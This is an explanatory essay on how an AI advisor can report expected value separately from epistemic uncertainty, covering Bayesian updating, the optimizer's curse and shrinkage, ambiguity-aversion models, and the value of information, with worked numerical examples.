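# Separating epistemic uncertainty from expected value in AI decision recommendations

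## What is the difference between an option's expected value and how much is known about it?

An AI advisor recommends one option over others, such as a drug for a patient or a supplier for a firm. Each recommendation depends on a judgment of how well the option will do on average (its expected value) and a judgment of how much anyone knows about it. These judgments can differ, since a well-tested option can be mediocre and an untested one excellent, but an advisor can easily combine them in a single score or tone of voice.

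Option A has succeeded 550 times in 1,000 tries, and option B has succeeded once in two. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. After that many tries of A, the advisor can treat its success rate as known and put it at 55%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes that people rarely know a probability with certainty outside textbook cases with dice and coins, so treating one as known is a choice to simplify. That choice is more reasonable for A than for B. A resembles the entry's example of a component with long, well-documented use, whose failure rate can be treated as known, while B resembles its example of a new type of component, for which experts' estimates need continual updating.

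The advisor needs a prior for B, meaning the probabilities it holds before taking the evidence into account. The simplest is the uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The evidence then turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities held afterwards. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the update rule for options of this kind. A beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), describes the belief about the success rate, and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β, so B's one success and one failure give a posterior of Beta(2, 2).

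The density of that posterior is 6θ(1 − θ), where θ is the success rate. It peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, since one success rules out a rate of 0 and one failure rules out a rate of 1. Most rates in between remain plausible, and the middle 90% of the probability runs from about 0.14 to 0.86.

An option's expected value is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For a beta distribution with a success worth 1, that is α/(α + β), so B's expected value is 2/4, or 0.50. This is also the probability that the next try of B succeeds. A's expected value is higher, at 0.55. But the area under B's curve above 0.55 is 1 − (3 × 0.55² − 2 × 0.55³), or about 0.425, so there is a 42.5% chance that B is the better option despite its lower expected value.

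B's expected value of 0.50 also depends heavily on the prior. If the advisor had seen many options like these and most had done badly, it might have started from Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.20. The same two results would then put B at 0.25, while A would only fall from 0.550 to 0.547. An expected value always depends on what the advisor believed beforehand, but after a thousand tries that belief has little effect.

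### Uncertainty about the rate and uncertainty about the result

Suppose someone will try either option A or option B once. A succeeds with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.50. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.497 for A and 0.500 for B, so by that measure the two options are almost equally risky.

If each option is tried once more and fails, B's posterior goes from Beta(2, 2) to Beta(2, 3), and its expected value drops from 0.50 to 0.40. A success would have raised it to 0.60. A's estimate falls by less than a thousandth. Russo and colleagues likewise observe that new results are unlikely to change the expectation much for an option that has already been tried a thousand times.

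What separates the options, then, is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could reduce. What they share is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes and which more evidence of the same kind would not reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the pair with a coin flip and a question about Swahili: does "kichwa" mean head or tail? A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the Swahili and nothing comparable settles the coin. They also cite a weather forecaster who is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, and whose best estimate on another occasion is 20% but shaky for want of data. A resembles the firm forecast and B the shaky one. (What counts as reducible is open to dispute, since a new kind of measurement can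 make apparent randomness predictable.)

The two kinds can be separated inside B by arithmetic. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025), a framework in which a language-model agent's uncertainty gives it a motive to interact with others, measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the belief about the rate. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The formula is

αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)],

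which for B gives 4/80, or 0.05. The total variance of one try of B is 0.25. The remaining 0.20 is aleatoric: it is the variance that would be left, on average, if someone told the advisor B's true rate. For A practically the whole variance, 0.2475, is aleatoric.

The 0.05 is hardly noticeable on a single try, but it becomes noticeable when someone commits to an option for many tries. A hundred tries of A should bring 55 successes, give or take 5 (one standard deviation). A hundred tries of B should bring 50, give or take 23. The luck of individual tries largely averages out, but the error about the rate does not, because all hundred tries share the same unknown rate. In practice, if B were failing, most people would notice after ten or so tries and go back to A, so ignorance about B is also an opportunity.

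Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that an agent that must decide immediately may have no use for the distinction, an argument they attribute to Bayesians. The distinction matters when the agent can refuse or delay the decision, or act to reduce its uncertainty. Many users of an AI advisor can do at least one of these.

### Three ways to blur the matter

An advisor who calls B "worse" is correct about expected values but leaves out how uncertain the verdict is. The same word would fit an option with 500 successes in 1,000 tries, but that option has less than a one in a thousand chance of a true rate above 0.55, against 42.5% for B, so the verdict on B is much closer to a guess. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) warns that when a risk assessment leaves epistemic uncertainty unstated, decision makers may choose badly on weakly supported information. Stating the uncertainty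 also lets readers see whether gathering more information would help. Someone who must choose only once, today, loses little by hearing only "worse", but someone who faces the same choice every week needs to know about the uncertainty because it is the reason to try B.

"Risky" is harder to interpret because the word has several established meanings, and whether B is riskier than A depends on which one is used. If risk is the probability of an unwanted event, B is a little riskier, with a 50% chance of failure against 45%. If it is the spread of outcomes, as in portfolio analysis, the two options are almost equally risky. In decision theory, a decision is "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities, which is true of A but not B. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) applies the decision theorists' terms to AI-assisted decisions. Under its definitions, B is a case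 of "ambiguity", where the probabilities are unknown but in principle knowable, while "uncertainty" is reserved for ill-defined problems. A user who is told that B is risky and chooses A to avoid a gamble will still be taking nearly the same gamble.

*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) found that English speakers tend to say "I am 90% sure" when they are uncertain because they lack knowledge, and "there is a 90% chance" when they are uncertain because the outcome is random. The pattern appeared in two years of New York Times articles and in experiments where participants chose the more natural wording. Listeners also drew different conclusions from the two forms. An advisor could follow the same usage by saying, "There is a 55% chance that a try of A succeeds, but I am only 57% sure that A is the better option."

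But wording alone is probably a weak safeguard. In an experiment with 185 participants, *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty* found that people's perceptions of the two kinds of uncertainty were strongly correlated, so someone told about one may well assume the other.

Professionals can tell them apart when the case is concrete, and they want different things from the system. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI prescribing, gave clinicians one scenario of each kind without naming the kinds. Of those who answered, 59.8% said the two called for fundamentally different approaches to review, while 22.7% would have handled both the same way. The study also asked what the system should show when it passes a case to a human:

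| What clinicians preferred to see | Aleatoric case | Epistemic case |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation from the system | 15.3% | 46.9% |

These are stated preferences, and no majority wanted the system to abstain even in the epistemic case. Still, the shift is large, and a clinician could not tell from the label "uncertain" alone which of the two cases applied.

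The third way to blur the two is to build an adjustment for uncertainty into a single score. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) gives a well-known example for ranking items on websites. Sorting by average rating puts an item with two positive ratings and no negative ones above an item with a hundred positive and one negative, which Miller considers plainly wrong. Miller proposes sorting by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of positive ratings. Having fewer ratings widens the interval and lowers the score. The formula gives A about 0.52 and B about 0.09 in the running example.

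This is a sensible rule for ordering a web page, and Miller states openly what the formula does. But a user who sees only the 0.09 can't distinguish B, an even bet with two results behind it, from an option that succeeded 113 times in 1,000. That option is almost certainly bad, yet it would get the same score to two decimal places. The adjustment can also raise a score, because an algorithm designed to try out unfamiliar options may add a bonus for being little known. A bonus of one standard deviation of the belief about the rate would lift B to 0.72 and leave A at 0.55. B can therefore score 0.09, 0.50 or 0.72 on the same evidence, depending on a design decision that the user may never hear about.

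### What a full recommendation could report

Finance addressed part of this problem in the 1950s, when Harry Markowitz and James Tobin developed portfolio analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, this method characterises each investment by two numbers, its expectation and its standard deviation, and investors decide for themselves how much weight to give each. The analyst therefore does not have to guess how cautious the client is and build that guess into a single score.

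Two numbers are not enough to distinguish A from B, because the standard deviation of a single try is nearly the same for both. A full recommendation could report four quantities.

| Quantity | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Spread of outcomes (standard deviation of one try) | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Epistemic uncertainty (standard deviation of the belief about the success rate) | 0, with the rate treated as known | 0.22 |
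| Worth of learning more | 0, with the rate treated as known | Depends on how many choices can still use the result |

The last row is the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing some evidence instead of choosing now, before subtracting the cost of the evidence. Nobody can calculate it from the other three rows alone, because it also depends on what decisions lie ahead. Health economists calculate it separately, and *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) gives guidance on doing so to people who decide whether to adopt a treatment or fund research on it.

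*Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, an evaluation of the app PTSD Coach for use in Sweden, reports the probability that the app is cost-effective separately from the value of removing all remaining uncertainty, on the grounds that even a very high probability can rest on quite uncertain evidence. The total value of removing that uncertainty assumes 988 users a year for five years. Similarly, the value of B's 42.5% chance of being the better option grows with the number of later choices that could use the answer. It adds nothing for someone who must choose once, with no time for a test.

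## Should an advisor mark an option down because little is known about it?

Option B's expected value is 0.50, based on two results, and a cautious advisor may want to quote a lower number. A raw estimate, such as the success rate in a handful of tries, would need a statistical correction. But 0.50 is already an average over everything that could be true of B, so lowering it needs some other justification. Expected-utility theorists think there is none, while defenders of ambiguity aversion think the user's own preferences may provide one.

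### Why the highest estimate disappoints

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described what they called the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value gets, on average, less than that estimate, even though none of the individual estimates is biased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest case. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chooser's average disappointment is 0.85. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

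The proof is short. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, let i be the option with the highest estimate, and let j be the option that is truly best. Then

V(i) − μ(i) ≥ V(i) − μ(j) ≥ V(j) − μ(j).

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than j, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than i. The estimates are unbiased, so the last term averages zero, and the disappointment on the left therefore averages zero or more.

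The curse weakens when the options really differ, though less quickly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, traced the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and not 0.22, even though the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. (Ben-Haim's notes still carry the old figures.)

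The bias from choosing the option with the highest estimate is also weaker when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the chooser picks an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, that chance falls to 50% and the bias disappears. An AI advisor that scores every option with the same model probably makes some shared errors, which cannot change how the options rank.

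### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

The curse also affects success rates. Suppose ten new options join A and B, each tried twice and each with a uniform prior on its success rate. A new option then has a one in three chance of having succeeded both times, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record. An advisor that ranks by raw success rate will put that option first and estimate its success rate at 100%. But its posterior is Beta(3, 1), which has a mean of 0.75, so such options will succeed on the next try 75% of the time.

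Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by their posterior means. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their paper's explanation of why this works. For any given true value, unbiased estimates average out to that value, but the chooser knows the estimate and not the true value. A posterior mean is the average true value given the estimates. Picking the highest posterior mean uses only those estimates, so it adds no bias.

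With normal distributions the correction has a simple form. Let the true value μ have a prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and let the estimate V equal μ plus an error with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the density of the estimate, which gives a posterior density proportional to

exp[−(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2s²].

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/s², and solving for μ gives

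posterior mean = m + b(V − m), with b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The factor b is the share of the distance between the prior mean and the estimate that survives. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a noisy one. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage. Suppose the prior has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and an advisor has estimates for two options, X and Y:

| Option | Raw estimate | Standard deviation of error | b | Shrunk estimate |
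|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Y | 7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |

Y now ranks above X, which would have needed a raw estimate of 13 to tie. X still has about a 21% chance of being the better option, but the advisor should no longer expect it to be.

Shrinkage pulls estimates towards the average for their kind, whether they start above or below it, so it is not a penalty on the unknown. A raw estimate of 1 with an error of 2, for example, would rise to 4.2. B's raw success rate of 0.50 equals the mean of the uniform prior, so shrinkage leaves it unchanged. Under the pessimistic prior, Beta(2, 8), the same rate shrinks to 0.25. An advisor that marks B down because of the pessimistic prior is therefore making a claim about how options like B usually turn out, which it should be able to defend.

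### When the correction changes the choice

Statisticians disagree about how much the optimizer's curse harms decisions, as opposed to forecasts. Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer is not necessarily choosing badly, but is too optimistic about what the choice will bring. For business experiments, *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimated and true value from regret, which is the loss from not deploying the treatment that was truly best. In the paper's simulations, no correction did best on every measure, and uncorrected estimates did best on regret.

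That finding depends on how much the options differ in reliability. In Berman and colleagues' basic set-up, outcomes have the same variance under every treatment, so a correction is unlikely to reorder the options. When all the errors have the same spread and all the options share a prior, b is the same for each option, and shrinkage preserves the ranking exactly.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated the opposite case in *The best cause will disappoint you*. An evaluator ranks 30 charities whose true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50 for half of the charities and 200 for the other half. Over ten thousand runs, a poorly measured charity had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time. Choosing between the two groups' front-runners by raw estimate picked the less effective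 charity in about 70% of runs. Shrinking the estimates, with a shrinkage factor b of 0.8 for the well-measured charities and 0.2 for the others, put the well-measured front-runner first in 90% of runs and made the choice correct in 75%.

Comparing B with A looks more like this simulation than like an experiment with equal groups, so an advisor that compares familiar options with novel ones should expect the correction to affect the choice as well as the forecasts. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an AI agent that improves prompts by testing variants, reports a chained gain of 29.4% from promoting the best variant in each cycle, but treats the figure as inflated. The measurement noise was larger than the spread of the true effects, so b is below one half and shrinkage removes more than half of each result's distance from the average.

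τ and s are hard to estimate. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the distributions come from. Nobody observes true values directly, so the spread of the estimates mixes real differences with errors. As titotal points out, an evaluator will correct too much if they ignore shared errors or forget that later scrutiny of the front-runners has already removed some of the luck. An advisor that stores its past forecasts alongside the outcomes can use them to estimate both quantities. An advisor without such a record has to choose a prior by judgment, but it can at least show the user how the ranking changes with that prior.

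### Counting the same ignorance twice

Under expected-utility theory, an advisor that has shrunk its estimates should not also mark an option down because little is known about it. The theory ranks options by their average utility, where utility measures how much each outcome matters to the person choosing. The shape of the utility function already reflects dislike of risk. If each further success matters less than the one before, an uncertain number of successes has a lower average utility than a certain number with the same mean.

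A single try of B needs no adjustment for how little is known about it. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, the average utility is 0.50, whether that estimate is based on two results or a thousand.

Lack of knowledge does matter when the user commits to a hundred tries, but the utility function already accounts for it. If the user's utility is the square root of the number of successes, a hundred tries of A are worth about 55 certain successes, the same as their average. A hundred tries of B average 50 successes but are worth only about 47 certain ones, because B's unknown success rate could turn out to be very low. If the advisor had also lowered its estimate of B's success rate because of this uncertainty, the same uncertainty would be counted twice.

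Option X above shows the error. Shrinking its estimate of 9 gives 5.8. An advisor who applies the same discount again "to be safe" gets 5.16, which gives the evidence a weight of 4% instead of the 20% it deserves. If another option is known to be worth 5.5, the user will then choose it over X and lose 0.3 on average. The health economist Karl Claxton uses similar reasoning to argue for adopting treatments based on their mean benefit.

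For example, GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, multiplies the effect found in studies of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence that treatment raises later incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. In titotal's view, adding an optimizer's-curse adjustment on top would be a mistake, since the 0.13 already allows for a lucky trial. But titotal also suspects that GiveWell judges each charity in isolation and so misses the effect of selecting among them. Even when an evaluator is careful and open, outsiders can struggle to tell which uncertainties a discount already accounts for.

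With an AI advisor, an option can be discounted several times for the same lack of evidence without anyone noticing, though each discount is defensible on its own. The model may shrink its estimate, a ranking rule may then replace that estimate with something like Miller's lower bound, and the user may read "limited evidence" beside the result and discount it again.

### Preferring known odds

Many people would still prefer to bet on known odds, even when the expected values are equal. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961. In one of his thought experiments, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People often prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins. They would likewise prefer an option with 500 successes in 1,000 tries to option B, although both have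 an expected value of 0.50.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn turns the instinct into a contradiction of expected-utility theory. In the version that Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use, the urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws one ball, and the possible bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
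|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ellsberg expected people to prefer "black" to "red", and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Both preferred bets have known odds, one in three for "black" and two in three for "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can produce both choices. The first implies that black is more likely than red, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow pays in both of its bets and so can't affect the choice between them. Experiments have mostly confirmed the prediction for gains, but in some experiments with losses people preferred unknown odds.

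Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known model of such choices in 1989. They replaced the single prior with a set of priors, C, and valued each bet f by its worst case:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Here u is utility and E_P is the average under the probabilities P. The rule is called maxmin expected utility because the chooser picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from conditions on preferences. Under the distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one, since the mixture can serve as a hedge. For the urn, let C contain every ratio of red to yellow. "Black" is then worth 10/3 and "red" 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 10/3 and "red or yellow" 20/3, so the rule reproduces both of Ellsberg's choices.

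Suppose a user regards both the uniform prior and Beta(2, 8) as reasonable for B. Under the maxmin rule, B is worth 0.25, the lower of its two expected values, so this user would choose a well-tested option with a 26% success rate over B. With the uniform prior alone, one further success would raise B to 0.60 and put it ahead of A. The maxmin user would need eight in a row before B moved ahead of A, as would someone who held only the Beta(2, 8) prior.

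A gentler model comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. It values a bet by

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

The inner average is the bet's expected utility if the probabilities π are correct. The function φ transforms that number, and the outer average weights the results by μ, the chooser's beliefs about which probabilities are correct. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, probabilities that give the bet a low expected utility count for more than those that give it a high one, and the chooser is ambiguity averse.

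For a single try of B, the inner average is the success rate θ, and μ is the Beta(2, 2) posterior. For each curve, the table shows the known success rate that a user with that curve would consider as good as B.

| Shape of φ | Known success rate as good as B |
|---|---|
| Straight line (no ambiguity aversion) | 0.50 |
| Square root of θ | 0.47 |
| Logarithm of θ | 0.43 |
| −1/θ | 0.33 |
| Limit of infinite ambiguity aversion | 0 |

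The last row is the maxmin rule applied to every possible success rate, a link that Klibanoff and colleagues point out. The 0.47 also matches the 47 successes in the hundred-try calculation, where the square-root utility function penalised the spread caused by the unknown rate. The smooth model allows a user to apply that penalty to a single try of B and value it at 0.47, whereas expected-utility theory applies no penalty to a single try and values it at 0.50.

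The model is useful to an advisor because it separates beliefs from taste. The advisor can supply μ, which represents beliefs about B's success rate, but the curve φ is a matter of taste and should come from the user. Larry Epstein challenged this separation in 2010 with new Ellsberg-style thought experiments. In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied that their model handles those cases without paradox.

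### Does ambiguity aversion survive learning?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objection concerns what happens when evidence arrives. Suppose a person who follows the maxmin rule must choose between "red or yellow", worth 20/3 on the original information, and "black or yellow", worth 10/3. Before choosing, the person can learn for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay. If it is not, updating every prior in the set puts the probability of black anywhere between 1/3 and 1. The worst case is then 10/3 for black and 0 for red, so the person will choose "black or yellow".

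Someone who foresees this switch would even pay to avoid the information. If they don't foresee it, they can do worse still. They may pay a small fee for an arrangement that lets them end up with "red or yellow", then switch to black on hearing that the ball is not yellow. This leaves them with "black or yellow", which they could have had without paying the fee.

The person could escape both problems by sticking to the original plan, but then money already spent influences later choices. Suppose a payment of 3 adds a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. The maxmin chooser pays and, if the ball is not yellow, bets on red. If the price is above 10/3, the same person declines and, if the ball is not yellow, bets on black. The remaining bets are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the person has already paid.

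Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person would find such behaviour embarrassing on reflection. They explain the choices Ellsberg described as a misapplied habit, which is sensible in ordinary life because whoever offers a bet with unknown odds may have fixed them. By this reasoning, an advisor has grounds for suspicion if a vendor selected B's two published results, and should include that suspicion in the prior, but has no such grounds if B is merely new.

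Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts most of the examples but denies that they are embarrassing. A theorist might want to allow a full range of attitudes to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what can still happen, and guarantee that people carry out the plan they first thought best. No theory can do all three in full, and Siniscalchi gives up the guarantee. On this view, the person who declines to hear about the yellow ball gives up information to avoid a later choice that the news would lead them to make and that they now want to prevent. If they could bind themselves to a plan, more information would never hurt, and in a variant of the example where the news is useful, they would strictly want it. Without the power to commit, the benefit and the harm of hearing the news in that variant exactly cancel. Siniscalchi agrees that failing to foresee one's own switch is irrational.

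This reply is a better defense of ambiguity aversion's coherence than of its usefulness to someone who chooses between A and B every week. None of the objections applies to a single choice with nothing further to learn, and a preference for known odds is hard to fault in that case. When the choice is repeated, an advisor that follows the maxmin rule may steer the user away from evidence unless it can also hold the user to a plan.

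### When the user's attitude is unknown

An advisor rarely knows which of these attitudes its user holds, and it should not assume its own, especially as researchers have measured ambiguity aversion in language models too. But it can often check whether the attitude would change its recommendation. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With the uniform prior and Beta(2, 8) in the set, A beats B under both, so the advisor can recommend A for a single try without taking a position on ambiguity.

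If the user also had grounds for Beta(8, 2), a prior under which most such options do well, A would no longer rank first under every prior. B's expected value under Beta(8, 2) would be 0.75. The advisor can report the prior mean at which the ranking changes. For a prior with the same weight as the uniform one, B overtakes A once the mean exceeds 0.60. A user who knows the field can judge whether a mean that high is plausible.

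A user's attitude to ambiguity starts to matter when the expected value favours the option with less evidence. Suppose the well-tested alternative to B had a success rate of 45% instead of A's 55%. A user with no ambiguity aversion or with the square-root curve should take B, but one with the logarithmic curve should not. Few users could say which curve describes them, but they could name the lowest known success rate they would accept instead of B. Anyone whose answer is below 45% should take the well-tested option. The advisor can leave B's expected value at 0.50 whatever the answer.

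## How much is it worth to learn more before choosing?

Someone who always picks the option with the higher expected value will pick A every time and never find out whether B is better, although there is a 42.5% chance that it is. Decision theorists measure the value of finding out in the same units as the value of the options, which here is the number of successes.

### Perfect information and test results

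Suppose someone could tell the user B's true success rate before the choice. The user would take B if the rate were above 0.55 and A otherwise. The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from choosing this way:

EVPI = E_θ[max over a of U(a, θ)] − max over a of E_θ[U(a, θ)].

Here a is an option, θ is whatever the chooser does not know, U(a, θ) is the utility of a when θ is true, and E_θ is the average over the chooser's current beliefs. The chooser learns θ before choosing in the first term and after choosing in the second.

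The second term is 0.55, the expected value of A. B's rate exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.425, and when it does, it averages 0.716, which is 0.166 better than A. Otherwise, the user takes A and gains nothing. Perfect knowledge of B is therefore worth 0.425 × 0.166, or about 0.071, for each decision that can use it. No test of B can be worth more than that, so an advisor can reject any test that costs more without examining its details.

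Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) popularised the corresponding calculation for imperfect evidence, the expected value of sample information. If x is the result of a test,

EVSI = E_x[max over a of E(U(a, θ) | x)] − max over a of E_θ[U(a, θ)].

Suppose the user can watch one free trial of B before making a single choice. Half the time the trial succeeds, B's expected value rises to 0.60, and the user takes B. The other half of the time B falls to 0.40 and the user takes A for 0.55. The average is 0.575, so the trial is worth 0.025. More trials are worth more, but with diminishing returns:

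| Free trials of B before the choice | Value per decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| Perfect information | 0.071 |

Three trials already give more than half the value of perfect information.

These values also depend on how often A succeeds. If A succeeded 90% of the time, perfect knowledge of B would be worth only 0.001, even though the epistemic uncertainty about B would be the same. If A succeeded 50% of the time, matching B's expected rate, that knowledge would be worth 0.094. An advisor that reports only its uncertainty about B therefore doesn't tell the user whether B is worth investigating.

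### Why free information does not hurt on average

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, people should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing". In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a proof that bears on it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage had independently proved the theorem in 1954.

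Let P(H_i) be the probability of hypothesis i, P(E_k | H_i) the probability of test result k if that hypothesis is true, and u_ij the utility of option j if it is true. Define

f(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij,

which is the part of option j's expected utility that comes from cases with result k. Someone who chooses now gets the best total, max_j Σ_k f(j, k). Someone who looks first can pick the best option for each result and so expects Σ_k max_j f(j, k). The second quantity is never smaller, because, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz puts the step, the maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the maxima. A person who looks first could always ignore the result and keep to the original choice, and would then do exactly as well as before.

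For one free trial of B, the figures are:

| | Trial succeeds | Trial fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Better of the two | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.575 |

The gain of 0.025 comes from B being better in one column and A in the other. If one option were best in every column, the information would be worth nothing. That happens under the pessimistic prior, which puts B at 0.25. Even seven successes in a row would raise B only to 0.53, which is not enough to overtake A, so running up to seven trials would not change the choice. Perfect information would still be worth about 0.0008, because B might actually be better than A.

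Good's theorem gives a reason to seek evidence about B without penalizing B for lacking it. But the theorem applies only to averages calculated with the chooser's own probabilities. If B's true success rate is 0.50, a trial of B will still succeed half the time, leading the user to choose the worse option.

The theorem also requires the information to be free in time and attention as well as money. Schwarz notes that the information must not itself change what the options are worth. The chooser must update by Bayes' rule and then pick the best option, and expected utility with a single set of probabilities must be the right standard. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the result does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. The maxmin chooser who would pay not to hear about the yellow ball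 is an example.

The condition about updating is probably the one that AI advice will break most often. For example, a user may have good grounds for the pessimistic prior but switch to B after seeing it succeed once. B's expected value is then 0.31, so free, accurate information has led the user to lose 0.24 in expected value on every later try. An advisor can reduce that risk by reporting the updated estimate along with the result.

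### Trying B in order to learn about it

Often the only way to test B is to use it. The user then gives up 0.05 in expected value on that try, getting B's 0.50 instead of A's 0.55, but the result adds 0.025 to the expected value of each later decision.

With only one decision to make, the user should choose A, because there is no later decision that learning about B could improve. With two decisions, A is still the better first choice, because choosing A twice yields 1.10, while trying B first yields 0.50 + 0.575 = 1.075.

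With three decisions the answer changes, but only just. If the user had to settle on one option after the first result, trying B would yield 0.50 + 2 × 0.575 = 1.65, exactly the same as A three times. But the user can change course again after the second result. Suppose B succeeds on the first try, which puts it at 0.60. If it succeeds again, the user stays with B at 0.667, and if it fails, B drops to 0.50 and the user goes back to A. The last two decisions are then worth

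0.60 + (0.60 × 0.667) + (0.40 × 0.55) = 1.22.

If B fails on the first try, the user takes A twice, for an expected total of 1.10. The expected total for starting with B is 0.50 + (0.5 × 1.22) + (0.5 × 1.10) = 1.66, compared with 1.65 for taking A all three times.

The same reasoning, worked backwards from the last decision, gives the figures for longer horizons. (The horizon is the number of decisions, counting the present one, in which the user can apply what they learn.)

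| Horizon | A every time | B first, then the best choice after each result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.075 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 5.79 |

In every row, A's expected value is 0.55 and B's is 0.50. The rows differ only in how many times the user will face the choice, and this changes which option the user should try first. Some algorithms approximate this calculation by adding an exploration bonus to the score of an option that has been tried only a few times. If a user will face the choice ten times, an advisor could instead explain that A is the better bet for a single try, but B is the better option to start with.

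Under these plans, for horizons of up to ten decisions, the user returns to A permanently if B fails on the first try. With a much longer horizon, it would be worth trying B again after a first failure.

The advantage at three decisions is also fragile. A one-off loss of 0.02 from setting up B, such as an hour of training, would reverse it. Slow feedback would too. If a drug takes a year to show its effect and the doctor must choose again next week, next week's decision can't use the result and shouldn't count towards the horizon.

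### Adopting a treatment and paying for research

Health services face the same two questions when a new treatment has little evidence behind it. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued for answering them separately. The decision to adopt the treatment should depend on its expected net benefit, which is the value of the health it brings minus its cost. The decision to commission research should depend on the value of information, added up over the patients whose treatment the research could improve. The "inference" in the title means the usual tests of statistical significance, which settle neither question. If the new treatment has the higher expected net benefit, a service that waits for a significant result before adopting it gives patients the treatment it expects to be worse in the meantime.

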